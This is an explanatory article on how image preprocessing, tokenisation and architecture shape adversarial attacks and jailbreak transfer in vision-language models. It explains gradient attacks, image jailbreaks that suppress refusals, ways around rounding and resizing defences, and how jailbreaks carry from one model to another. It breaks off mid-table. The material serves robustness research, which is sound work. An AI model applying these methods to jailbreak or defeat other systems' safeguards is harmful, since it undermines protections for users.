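# How architecture, tokenisation and preprocessing change adversarial test results for vision-language models

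## From image file and prompt to model input

A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt and answers in text. In an adversarial test, a researcher alters the input to make the model fail and records how often it does. The result depends on both the model's weights and the software that prepares its input. This software decodes the image, resizes it, rescales its pixel values and splits it into pieces, while a tokeniser splits the prompt into tokens. Two models given the same file and prompt can therefore compute on quite different numbers.

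Most open models combine a pretrained vision encoder (a network that turns pieces of an image into vectors, or lists of numbers) with a pretrained language model. Developers train a few layers between the two, called the connector, so that the language model can use the encoder's vectors much as it uses words. Models built this way are called adapter-based models. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that many attack studies use, is one of the simplest examples.

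### The adapter-based pipeline

A program first decodes the image file into a grid of pixels, each with a red, green and blue value between 0 and 255. Decoding a PNG file recovers the saved values exactly. JPEG compression discards fine detail, so the decoded values differ slightly from the originals. The preprocessing pipeline consists of decoding and all the later steps up to the encoder's input.

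The pipeline next sets the image's size. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two conventions. Under fixed resolution, the pipeline brings every image to one square size, with padding or cropping if needed. Under dynamic resolution, the size follows the input, so an object keeps roughly its original number of pixels. Either way, each new pixel is a weighted average of nearby old pixels. The default filter for Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba, is bicubic (Hugging Face, *Qwen2-VL* documentation). Shrinking an image therefore blends neighbouring pixel values, including any small changes an attacker has made to them.

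Some developers instead cut a large picture into tiles of a fixed size, often 448×448 pixels, and the encoder processes each tile separately. The pipeline in *Qianfan-VL* (2025) allows up to twelve tiles and adds the whole picture, resized to 448×448, so that the model also gets the overall scene.

Tiling can respond differently to image size than dynamic resolution does. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared InternVL, an open family that tiles, with the QwenVL family, which resizes the whole picture. InternVL's code chooses the tile grid by the picture's shape and uses the picture's area only to break ties. When the image size increased from 224 to 2048 pixels, InternVL's number of tiles stayed the same for 70.2% of the questions, and its number of visual tokens (the vectors that the language model receives for the image) typically grew by a factor of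 only 1.22. For QwenVL, the number of visual tokens grew by a factor of 34 to 88. InternVL can therefore greatly enlarge a small picture before encoding it.

Normalisation then puts the pixel values on the scale used to train the encoder. The program divides each value by 255, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. Qwen2-VL has a separate mean for each colour (about 0.48, 0.46 and 0.41) and standard deviations between 0.26 and 0.28. In a preprocessor config file for a model that uses the newer Qwen3-VL processor, all three means and all three standard deviations are 0.5. A change of 8 brightness levels becomes about 0.12 on the first scale and 0.06 on the second. A researcher who sets the same limit in normalised units for both models will therefore unknowingly allow different changes in brightness. The difference in scale does not make either encoder more exposed than the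 other, since each was trained on its own scale.

The encoder divides the normalised picture into non-overlapping square patches, usually 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A 14-pixel patch holds 14×14×3 = 588 numbers, which the first layer turns into a single vector. Later layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of fur comes to reflect the dog around it.

Vision-language models often share image encoders, so there are considerably fewer encoders than models. LLaVA-1.5 uses the CLIP encoder, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. Google's SigLIP uses the same idea with a different training objective. Google's Gemma 3 has a SigLIP encoder of about 417 million parameters, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The encoder of Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL began as a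 copy of SigLIP, according to *VTCBench* (2025), and Qwen3-VL's began as a copy of SigLIP-2, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The developers of both models kept training their copies, so encoders with a common origin can have different weights.

Connectors vary more. LLaVA-1.5 uses two fully connected layers to turn each patch vector into one visual token. By default, Hugging Face's *LLaVa* implementation takes those patch vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer. According to *Counting Circuits* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL joins four adjacent patch vectors, then uses two fully connected layers to reduce them to one token. Gemma 3 averages a 64×64 grid of patch vectors down to 16×16, then applies a single linear layer. Qwen3-VL adds another route, which feeds features from several encoder layers into matching layers of the language model.

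Software first wraps the prompt in a template with markers for the user's turn, the assistant's turn and the position of the image. Each LLaVA checkpoint was trained with one particular template, which depends on the language model behind it, and Hugging Face advises users to let the library apply the right one. The text tokeniser then splits the prompt into words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with its number. Hugging Face's configuration for Qwen2-VL specifies a vocabulary of 152,064 entries. The library also repeats the image marker once for every visual token and puts the connector's vectors in those places. The language model receives the image and text as a single sequence and generates its answer one token at a time.

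An attacker can make a pixel in the image slightly brighter, but can change the text prompt only by swapping one piece of text for another.

### One photograph under several pipelines

*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes LLaVA-1.5's pipeline as padding each image to a square and resizing the square to 336×336 pixels. A 1600×1200 photograph is padded to 1600×1600, so the resize shrinks it by a factor of 1600/336, or about 4.8. With 14-pixel patches, the resized square has 336/14 = 24 patches along each side, or 24×24 = 576 in total. The connector doesn't merge any patches, so there are also 576 visual tokens. The photograph fills only 336×252 pixels of the square, so 432 patches cover the photograph and the other 144 hold padding.

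Qwen2-VL also has 14-pixel patches, but it uses dynamic resolution and its connector merges 2×2 blocks of patches, so each side of the image must be a multiple of 28 pixels. The nearest multiples are 57×28 = 1596 and 43×28 = 1204, so the photograph loses four pixels of width, gains four of height and otherwise keeps its scale. The encoder produces 114×86 = 9,804 patches, and after merging the language model receives 57×43 = 2,451 visual tokens. Each covers a 28×28 square of the original photograph, compared with about 67×67 for a LLaVA-1.5 token.

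Both calculations agree with the models' documentation, though each needs a qualification, which for LLaVA-1.5 concerns padding. In *image processing is different from the github version*, a user named enhaoz reported that the Hugging Face release seemed to crop images to a square without padding, whereas the developers' original code pads them first, and that the two releases gave different answers. According to Hugging Face's documentation, users have to turn padding on themselves to match the original implementation's output, which supports the report. A square crop of the photograph keeps 1200×1200 pixels, discards a quarter of the scene and shrinks the rest by a factor of 3.6 instead of 4.8. Attacks on LLaVA-1.5 in two different papers may therefore have been tested on differently prepared images.

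Qwen2-VL may shrink the photograph before tokenising it, depending on the size cap in use. Hugging Face's image processor has a default cap of 28×28×1280 pixels, or 1,003,520, and MaxText, another software library, has the same default in its resizing routine for a later Qwen model. The photograph has 1.92 million pixels, so this cap would reduce its width and height by a factor of about 1.4 and yield at most 1,280 visual tokens. But Qwen gives a default range of 4 to 16,384 visual tokens per image for the released 2-billion-parameter model, which would allow the full-size photograph's 2,451 tokens. Which cap applies depends on whether the software loads the model's own settings or falls back on the library's, and users can override both.

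The number 28 is the patch size of 14 multiplied by the 2 of the 2×2 merge, according to *Multimodal Data Processing*, the manual for the VeOmni training framework. Hugging Face instead takes the 2 from the "temporal patch size", a setting for video frames. This mistake doesn't change the result here because both settings happen to equal 2.

The newer Qwen3-VL has 16-pixel patches and the same 2×2 merge, so its multiple is 32. At 896×896 pixels, the formulas in *VTCBench* give 784 visual tokens for Qwen3-VL and 1,024 for Qwen2.5-VL. The photograph is 50 multiples of 32 wide and 37.5 high, so the count is 1,850 or 1,900 depending on how the code rounds a half. The configuration file with the 0.5 values also contains two upper limits, 16,777,216 pixels and 1,310,720, and only the smaller one would shrink this photograph. Keras' *qwen3 5 image converter* documentation lists the larger one as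 the default for Qwen3.5. Reading a settings file may therefore not be enough, and a careful tester will print the size of the array that reaches the encoder.

InternVL splits the photograph into a grid of up to twelve tiles. Only a four-by-three grid has exactly the photograph's 4:3 shape. That grid measures 1792×1344 pixels, so the pipeline enlarges the picture slightly. At 256 tokens per tile, the twelve tiles produce 3,072 tokens, not counting any extra view of the whole scene.

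| Pipeline | What reaches the encoder | Scale of the photograph's long side | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with padding | 336×336, of which 336×252 is photograph | 4.8 times smaller | 576 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with a square crop | 336×336, from the central 1200×1200 pixels | 3.6 times smaller | 576 |
| Gemma 3 | 896×896 | 1.8 times smaller | 256 |
| Qwen2-VL under the library's default cap | About 1 million pixels | 1.4 times smaller | At most 1,280 |
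| Qwen2-VL below its cap | 1596×1204 | Almost unchanged | 2,451 |
| Qwen3-VL below its cap | 1600×1184 or 1600×1216 | Unchanged | 1,850 or 1,900 |
| InternVL with tiles | Twelve tiles of 448×448 | 1.12 times larger | 3,072 |

These models are all open, so anyone can look up or measure the values. The companies behind commercial products mostly do not publish these values for their models.

### Early-fusion models

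Developers train an early-fusion model from the start on images and text together, after turning both into one shared set of tokens, rather than joining a pretrained encoder to a finished language model. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, studied Meta's Chameleon, a family of early-fusion models that they described at the time as the only open one.

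Decoding and resizing work much as before. Chameleon's image tokeniser then compresses the picture into 1,024 vectors, but instead of passing these along as an adapter-based model would, it replaces each one with an entry from a fixed list of codes, so each piece of the picture is represented by a number from a list, just as a piece of a word is. A slight change to the pixels either leaves a code as it was or switches it to a different one, whereas in an adapter-based model it always slightly changes what the language model receives.

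Developers use the term "early fusion" more loosely than this. Meta applies it to Llama 4 (2025) because text and vision tokens enter one backbone trained on both, yet the model has a separate vision encoder based on MetaCLIP, Meta's counterpart to CLIP. Qwen claims "early fusion training" for Qwen3.5. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, 2025), only late-fusion models have a separate vision encoder, so Llama 4 would count as late-fusion. For adversarial testing, the label matters less than whether the model converts the image into discrete codes before processing it. Chameleon's tokeniser does this, and a finding about it has no obvious bearing on a model without such a tokeniser.

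### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that someone has computed in order to make a model fail. For images, researchers usually limit how far any single pixel value may move, and that limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. A common choice is 8/255, which lets each colour value shift by at most 8 of its 255 steps and is hard to see in most photographs. Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, state the attacker's problem in the standard form:

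max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, δ the perturbation, f the model, y the correct answer and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The term ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. The formula does not specify which stage of the pipeline x comes from. A researcher may perturb the submitted file or the small square image produced by resizing. In the second case, the perturbation does not have to remain effective through the resizing step.

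An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute anything from them. An attacker with black-box access can only send images and prompts and read the replies, like most users of a commercial product. An attacker without the weights can build the attack on a different model, the surrogate, and then try it on the model they want to fool, the target. The attack transfers if it also works on the target. Researchers testing a defence must also distinguish attacks that ignore the defence from adaptive attacks, whose designers have full knowledge of it.

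Gradient attacks use white-box access. In training, a developer computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker does the same calculation for each pixel, keeping the weights fixed, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) does this once, moving every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one. Auto-PGD also adjusts its step size automatically, so the researcher doesn't have to guess a good value. In 2024 Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran all three at ε = 8/255, with 100 steps for PGD and Auto-PGD, on a LLaVA-style model with a 224-pixel CLIP encoder. Its score on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, was 73.9 on clean images,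 57.9 under FGSM, 31.7 under PGD and 27.6 under Auto-PGD. This order of strength usually holds, but not always. On another question set, OK-VQA, their 13-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 15.7 under PGD and 23.1 under Auto-PGD. A score under attack is only an upper limit on the model's robustness, because a better attack might lower it further.

Those last figures are robust accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly under attack. The other common measure, attack success rate, is the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. It requires a rule for what counts as success and a baseline. When Rando and colleagues gave Chameleon harmful requests without an attack, separate judge models scored 2.5% of the replies as unsafe and 77.5% as refusals. The remaining 20% were neither, so a fall in refusals does not necessarily mean an equal rise in successful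 attacks.

### What the attacker is after

The easiest goal for an attacker is to cause any wrong answer. Researchers call this an untargeted attack, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues studied attacks of this kind. If a photograph shows two people and the prompt asks how many there are, both "three" and "a bicycle" count as successes. The attacker only needs to corrupt the information that the encoder passes on.

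Making the model describe a photograph of a dog as a photograph of a truck is harder than making it give just any wrong description. The attacker must steer the encoder's vectors towards a chosen meaning, not just away from the true one. The scoring rule also affects the result more. On the same images and model, a researcher who accepts any mention of a truck will report a higher success rate than one who requires a particular sentence.

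The third goal is a jailbreak, which means getting the model to produce output it should refuse to give. In the experiments of Rando and colleagues, the text contained the harmful request, and the image was used only to stop the model from refusing it. They did not limit how much the image could be changed, since the attacker doesn't need it to look like anything. The attack has to overcome the language model's safety training, which can differ between two products with the same encoder.

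An image that corrupts the encoder's output may be ideal for the first goal, but it is useless for the third, which requires a coherent reply. Rando and colleagues ran into this problem when testing a defence that often reduced the model's replies to strings of symbols. The judge models scored some of that gibberish as successful jailbreaks, so for that defence the researchers stopped counting any reply with more than 15 special characters.

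## What theory says about when an attack carries over

An adversarial image built on one model fools a second model only if the perturbation survives the second model's preprocessing and the second network responds to it much as the first did. Elementary linear algebra explains most of the effect of preprocessing. According to an influential 2025 theory, whether an attack transfers between the networks themselves depends on where in the model it enters. The theory's theorem is sound, but its application to real images is open to dispute.

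### What resizing does to a perturbation

Resizing is a linear map, because the weights it gives to the old pixels depend on the two image sizes and on the filter, but not on what the picture shows. If x is the submitted image written out as a list of numbers, the resized image is Ax, and each row of the matrix A holds the weights for one output pixel. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, write nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing in this form. When an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the resized result is

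A(x + δ) = Ax + Aδ

The encoder therefore receives the ordinary small picture plus Aδ. The perturbation budget limits δ, while any damage comes from Aδ.

Suppose an attacker changes four neighbouring pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8 brightness levels. A pipeline that halves the row by averaging each pair gets (8 − 8)/2 = 0 both times, so the encoder sees a clean image. A pipeline that keeps the first pixel of each pair and discards the second gets +8 throughout. If it kept the second pixel instead, it would get −8 throughout, which is the attack with its sign reversed. Other perturbations within the same budget are less fragile:

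| Change to the four pixels | After averaging pairs | After keeping the first of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| +8, −8, +8, −8 | 0, 0 | +8, +8 |
| +8, 0, +8, 0 | +4, +4 | +8, +8 |
| +8, +8, +8, +8 | +8, +8 | +8, +8 |

A gradient attack computes Aᵀg, where g is the gradient at the small image. If the attacker believes that the target keeps first pixels, this gradient is zero at every discarded pixel, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one row of the table to another. If the target actually averages, the arbitrary values left at those pixels determine whether the attack keeps none, half or all of its intended strength. The opposite mistake is harmless in this example, because an attacker who assumes that the target averages will move both pixels of a pair the same way. A wrong guess about A therefore weakens the attack most when the perturbation varies from one pixel to the next.

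In 2022, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how preprocessing affects black-box attacks on ResNet-18, an image classifier. They recorded the average size of the perturbations each attack found, where size is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. One attack's perturbations averaged 3.6 without preprocessing. When a nearest-neighbour resize first shrank the images from 1024 to 224 pixels a side, the average rose to 16.5, but a version of the attack that accounted for the resize averaged 3.7.

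The number of pixels dropped in resizing explains the gap. Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024 to 224 keeps about one pixel in 21. If a perturbation is spread evenly over the image, only 1/21 of its squared size is in the pixels that are kept, so the whole perturbation must grow by a factor of √21, or about 4.6, to have the same effect. The measured ratio, 16.5/3.6, is also about 4.6.

Under bilinear resizing, the attack needed a perturbation of size 25.5 without knowledge of the resize and 6.0 with it. Knowledge doesn't fully offset the effect of resizing here because several source pixels must change to shift one output pixel, and this measure of size counts the change to each of them. A limit on each separate pixel value, such as ε = 8/255, doesn't depend on how many pixels change. In the table's last row, for example, a block of +8 is still +8 after averaging.

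Transfer studies can overstate how well attacks carry over if they leave out the target's preprocessing. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that earlier studies of image classifiers often fed adversarial images straight into the target network, or only resized them to fit. The targets looked less vulnerable once the researchers restored each one's usual resizing and cropping.

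Two programs that both offer bilinear resizing can apply different matrices A. Many resizing routines sample only a few source pixels for each output pixel, while others apply antialiasing, which blends in all the nearby pixels. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) notes that Pillow, a common Python image library, applies antialiasing by default. The extreme case is the image-scaling attack, in which a large picture turns into a different picture when a program shrinks it. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), such attacks are possible because many source pixels have little or no influence on the output. Area scaling averages whole regions, so it uses every source pixel.

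*Downscaling Attack and Defense* also shows that an attack built for the wrong input size can fail as a targeted attack but still do some untargeted damage. Its attack images hid a 299-pixel picture inside a 2000-pixel one. VGG, a classifier with a different input size, almost never gave the hidden picture's label, but it became worse at recognising the visible picture.

An attacker who doesn't know A can look for a perturbation that works under many versions of it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) tested this on face recognition systems, where each face detector prepares the image differently. Building the likely transformations into the attack improved transfer to every detector tested. When the attacker's preprocessing matched the target's, the same change weakened the attack somewhat, but not enough to lower the success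 rate.

### Why rounding and code lookup block the gradient

The algebra above fails at any step that rounds. For example, a pipeline might reduce 256 brightness levels to 16, spaced 17 apart. If an attacker raises a pixel from 102, which is one of these levels, to 110, rounding returns it to 102 and the change disappears. A pixel at 105 also rounds to 102, but the same increase takes it to 113, which rounds to 119. The encoder then receives a change of 17, more than twice what the attacker made.

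A gradient attack cannot distinguish between these two pixels. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to a pixel equals its slope with respect to the rounded value multiplied by the slope of the rounding function. Rounding is a step function, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. The product is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow.

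Chameleon's image tokeniser has the same property in more dimensions. The gradient is zero wherever a small change doesn't alter the code, and undefined at the boundary where the code switches.

A zero gradient is weak protection because the output can still change. Attackers use the real rounding step to compute the model's output, but replace it with a smoother function to compute the gradient. The simplest substitute is the identity function, as *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) explains for simple defences that compress an image or reduce its colours. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021), reviewing the earlier literature, reports that such approximations broke most preprocessing defences. Researchers have since built substitutes for image tokenisers too.

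Sitawarin and colleagues found that an attack needed a perturbation of 3.6 without preprocessing. When colours were rounded to 4 bits, an attack that ignored the rounding needed 9.7, while one that used a smooth approximation of it needed only 3.1. For JPEG compression at quality 60, the corresponding figures were 9.2 and 1.5. Both informed attacks needed smaller perturbations than the attack without preprocessing, perhaps because a small change was often enough to move a value to the next level, as with the pixel at 105.

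Knowing the preprocessing steps helped an attack less when several were chained, as they are in real pipelines. With resizing, then cropping, then JPEG compression, a targeted attack needed 283.1 when it ignored these steps and 153.7 when it accounted for them, compared with 19.1 on the classifier without preprocessing.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Once the preprocessing matches, whether an attack transfers depends on the networks. Adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, and text jailbreaks often transfer between language models. However, Schaeffer et al. mostly could not transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models (*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*). Gupta et al. (2025) proposed an explanation in a paper they later revised as *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*. They distinguish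 changes to the input, which every model receives in the same form, from changes to the vectors inside one model.

Their theorem concerns a very simple network. It turns an input x into a vector φ(x) of H numbers, its representation, and then takes a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Now take any invertible H×H matrix Q and build a second network with the representation φ′(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights w′ = Qᵀw. Its output is

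w′ · φ′(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give the same answer to every input, though they store the information in different coordinates.

The equation above holds for every input, so if an attacker changes x to x + δ, both networks output w · φ(x + δ) and the attack does the same harm to both. This is true for any invertible matrix Q, and the attacker doesn't need to know Q.

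Suppose instead that the attacker adds a vector v directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · v, and the second's changes by w′ · v, which equals w · (Qv). The two changes generally differ.

The case H = 2 shows why. Suppose two networks store the same two numbers in opposite orders, and the first network outputs its first number while the second outputs its second. Adding 1 to the first number in each network raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged. But an input that raises the quantity they both output will raise both outputs equally, because each network stores that quantity in the position it reads from.

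### How much survives a random rotation

Gupta and colleagues then ask how much harm carries over if Q is a random rotation (the set they draw from also includes reflections). For a vector v of limited length, the attacker does most harm to the first network by pointing v in the direction of w. The transfer ratio R is the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first:

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

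A ratio of 1 means full transfer, 0 means no effect, and a negative value means that the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. A random rotation sends w in a uniformly random direction, so R behaves like a single coordinate of a random vector of length 1. Positive and negative values are equally likely, which makes the mean 0. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average of R² is 1/H. That is the variance, and the standard deviation is 1/√H. For large values of R, the paper proves the bound

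Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

The 7-to-8-billion-parameter language models in the paper's experiments have H = 4096, so the standard deviation of R is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the chance that |R| reaches 0.1 is below 3 in a billion. The average of |R| is about 0.012, so an attacker would typically have to push about 80 times as hard to do the same harm, and half the time the push would go in the wrong direction.

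As representations get wider, strong transfer becomes exponentially unlikely, but weak transfer declines only as 1/√H. Going from H = 1024 to H = 4096 only halves the standard deviation of R, from 0.031 to 0.016, but it cuts the bound on the chance that |R| reaches 0.1 from about 1.2% to less than 3 in a billion.

The even chance of pushing the wrong way holds for any fixed v that the attacker chooses without knowing Q. If a new target's rotation is independent of the surrogate networks' rotations, using eight surrogates to find v gives no better odds than using one. This is a strong prediction for real models, and it fails wherever their coordinates have something in common.

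### What the experiments found

In their first experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained attacks on ten ResNet18 image classifiers. Universal perturbations (a single pattern added to many images) worked about as well, or slightly worse, on the other classifiers as on the one used to build them. The researchers then perturbed the vectors at inner layers instead of the pixels. These attacks were just as effective on the original classifier but failed on the others, even though all ten had the same architecture. This is the paper's clearest result, and it shows the theorem's contrast between the two kinds of attack in real networks.

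The second experiment used soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed before the prompt's token vectors and need not correspond to any words. These vectors must match the model's width, so the researchers sorted eight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families into three groups of equal width and compared models only within each group. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on another in its group. The researchers acknowledge that this conclusion is limited because the method was unstable and many attempts failed even on the model they were built on.

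Soft prompts did transfer consistently among 13 closely related models, whose weights differed only slightly. The researchers made these models by fine-tuning one 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saving versions along the way. Many of the prompts had the same success rate on the other models as on their source model.

To see whether geometry could explain this, they ran the same 100 texts through pairs of models and compared the resulting vectors. Cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point the same way, was above 0.9 between the fine-tuned relatives and below 0.05 between independently developed models. They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which, as *AnchorRep* (2026) explains, compares the relations between examples instead of the raw activations, so rotating all of a model's vectors leaves it unchanged. CKA was above 0.99 for the relatives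 and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independently developed models. Some of the independent pairs therefore seemed to arrange the texts almost identically but in unrelated coordinates, which is close to what the theorem assumes. But the formula printed in the paper has no centring step, so a large component common to all of a model's vectors could inflate these scores.

The third experiment returned to vision-language models, using 16 from Prismatic, a suite of adapter-based models. For each of eight pairs, the researchers searched for a text suffix that would jailbreak both models, then tried it on the remaining 14 with new harmful requests. Success ranged from 0 to 100%, and every suffix worked on at least some of the other models. Text attacks can therefore transfer where image attacks had not, but transfer isn't guaranteed.

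The comparison with images is also less direct than it looks. The models received no image in these tests, so the suffixes were attacking their language models. The 16 models came from four families, so many targets were related to the attacked pair. The soft-prompt experiment had already found that an attack on representations can transfer between related models.

In the last experiment, the researchers perturbed the vectors that an image produces after the connector, rather than the image file, using only the language model that follows. These attacks did transfer. The abstract of the 2025 paper attributes this to representations that align after the connector. But in the paper's measurements with 100 photographs, no pair of models had similar vectors for the same images after the connector, although CKA was high for some groups. Models built on the same language model represented the images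 almost identically by its last layer.

These observations would fit together if the language models have similar input embedding spaces but each connector maps the same image to a different place in that space. An attack inserted after the connector bypasses this difference, but an attacker who can only upload images can't insert one there.

### Real models are neither identical nor unrelated

The theorem guarantees that an input attack transfers between networks that agree on every possible input, but real models agree, at best, on most ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this gap matters, using small networks trained on an artificial task. Each network had to recognise more classes than it had internal dimensions, so the directions for different classes could not all be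 at right angles. A change meant for one class therefore also affects others, and attacks exploit this interference. Although all the networks were more than 95% accurate, the share of attacks that transferred from one to another ranged from 5% to 98%, and it was higher for networks that arranged their class directions more similarly.

Two networks can thus do the same job almost equally well and share hardly any weaknesses, even though the attacker changes only the input. This doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues. For networks like these, the best perturbation is proportional to Wᵀn, where W is the matrix that turns the input into the representation and n is the difference between the readout directions of the two classes. Changing coordinates with Q replaces W by Q⁻¹W and n by Qᵀn, and the two changes cancel:

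(Q⁻¹W)ᵀ(Qᵀn) = Wᵀn

Rotating all the feature directions together has no effect on an attack on the input, because the angles between them determine which inputs interfere. "Geometric alignment" therefore covers two conditions. To carry over, an attack on the input needs similar relations between features, and an attack on the vectors themselves also needs the same coordinates.

Research on text jailbreaks supports the first condition. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 adversarial prompts on 20 open language models and compared all 380 ordered pairs. They measured similarity by checking, for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, whether two models placed the same other prompts closest to it. Rotating a model's representations does not affect this measure. In very similar pairs, a jailbreak's strength on one model was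 always a good predictor of its success on the other. This was also true of some dissimilar pairs, so similarity was not necessary. The prediction score measures how well one model's results rank the prompts for the other, so it can be high even if few prompts succeed.

They also trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts. This made the two more similar, and jailbreaks built on the imitator then transferred better to the original. This intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation, though it comes from only three pairs of models.

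The published version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), adds that persona-based jailbreaks transfer far more often than cipher-based ones. Both enter the model as text, so where an attack enters cannot alone explain the difference.

The assumption that independently trained models differ by a random rotation is also too strong. If Q were known, an attacker could insert Q⁻¹v into the second network and do the full harm, since w′ · (Q⁻¹v) = w · v. Researchers can partly learn such a map between real models. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained one for each of several pairs of language models and checked whether a translated vector landed nearest to the right one of 20 questions. For three pairs of ordinary text-generating models, it did so 45–50% of the time, against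 5% by chance.

The translated vectors were harder to use. Cárdenas Piepereit inserted them while the second model was writing, but they moved its output towards the right question for only one of the three pairs, in 23.3% of 30 trials compared with none in the control. This is a small preprint by a single author. But *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) also uses learned maps to transfer steering vectors (which alter a model's behaviour from inside) between models. Mismatched coordinates therefore mainly hinder an attacker who cannot see inside the target.

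The preprint also gives a reason to distrust CKA. For one pair of models, CKA was about 0.01 after training but 0.81 for untrained copies with random weights, which have no knowledge to share. A measure based on nearest neighbours gave the expected order, with 0.18–0.30 for trained models and 0.05–0.06 for untrained ones. *The Platonic Defense* (2026), which studies encoders trained without labels, found trained models 30 to 100 times more aligned than untrained ones on both of its metrics, including CKA. The choice of metric and model can evidently change whether trained or untrained models appear more aligned, so the CKA scores in Gupta and colleagues' paper are weak support by themselves.

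### Is an image an attack on the representation?

To explain the failed image jailbreaks, Gupta and colleagues also argue that an image acts on a vision-language model like a change to its representation, because it passes through a connector specific to that model. In the 2026 version, they describe text as entering through a shared, discrete tokeniser instead.

Images cannot literally behave like soft prompts, because an attacker changes pixels, which are the model's input. Suppose a vision-language model is altered so that the connector's output is rotated by Q⁻¹ and the rotation is undone just before the language model reads it. The new model gives the same answer to every image, so every adversarial image works on it exactly as before. A soft prompt made for the original model and inserted between the two rotations would almost certainly fail. The mismatch between connectors, which the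 2026 version calls a natural defence, therefore protects a model only if it changes how the model responds to images.

Text differs from images less than the argument suggests. Both inputs start out the same for every model and soon become specific to one model. Llama 3's vocabulary has roughly 128,000 entries, fewer than Qwen2's, so the same suffix can be split into different tokens for the two models, and each model then looks up its own vectors for those tokens.

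These objections don't rule out a looser reading, in which two vision-language models may agree on ordinary photographs but respond quite differently to slightly altered ones, because their developers trained the encoders and connectors separately and nothing in that training made the models agree on altered images. An attacker can change an image continuously until it is unlike anything in either model's training data, while a text attacker has to use existing tokens. On this reading, different vectors after the connector are a symptom of different behaviour on altered images. To test which reading is right, researchers would need pairs of models that respond alike to altered images but produce different vectors after the connector. The rotated model and its original are an artificial pair of this kind, and the attack transfers perfectly between them.

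The attacker's goal may also explain part of the failure to transfer. Gupta and colleagues note that the published cases of successful image transfer involve easier or different tasks: images whose visible content carries the attack, attacks that provoke toxic output in general, and attacks aimed at one specific output. The failed attacks had to make a single image override a model's refusals for any request. Gupta and colleagues do not establish which of these differences matters most.

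The theory does not easily explain early-fusion models such as Chameleon. Chameleon takes in images as discrete codes, as it does text, yet Rando and colleagues found that image jailbreaks transferred poorly between Chameleon models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these models represent images too differently from one another for the attacks to transfer, but they did not measure this difference and tested only adapter-based models.

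## Experiments that change the vision encoder, resolution or language model

The theory leaves open which parts of a real model make it vulnerable to attack. To find out, researchers build several models that differ in one component, attack each with white-box access and compare the scores. They can't fully isolate that component, though. For example, a connector trained for one encoder doesn't work with another, so swapping the encoder usually means retraining the connector and the language model too.

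In the main study of this kind, from 2024, Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked a series of LLaVA-style models on 1,000 examples from each of six tasks. The models caption pictures from COCO and Flickr30k, and answer questions about pictures from VQAv2, OK-VQA, TextVQA and VizWiz. Captions receive a CIDEr score, which measures how closely the wording matches captions that people wrote for the same picture, with more weight on distinctive phrases. Good models score above 100 on COCO, since CIDEr isn't a percentage. All the attacks were untargeted, and the figures below are for a budget of 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

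### Four encoders with one language model

Bhagwatkar and colleagues first joined four encoders to Vicuna 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Besides CLIP and SigLIP, they used DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, and an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. All four take 224-pixel images. The COCO scores were:

| Encoder | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Auto-PGD | Auto-PGD at 4/255 |
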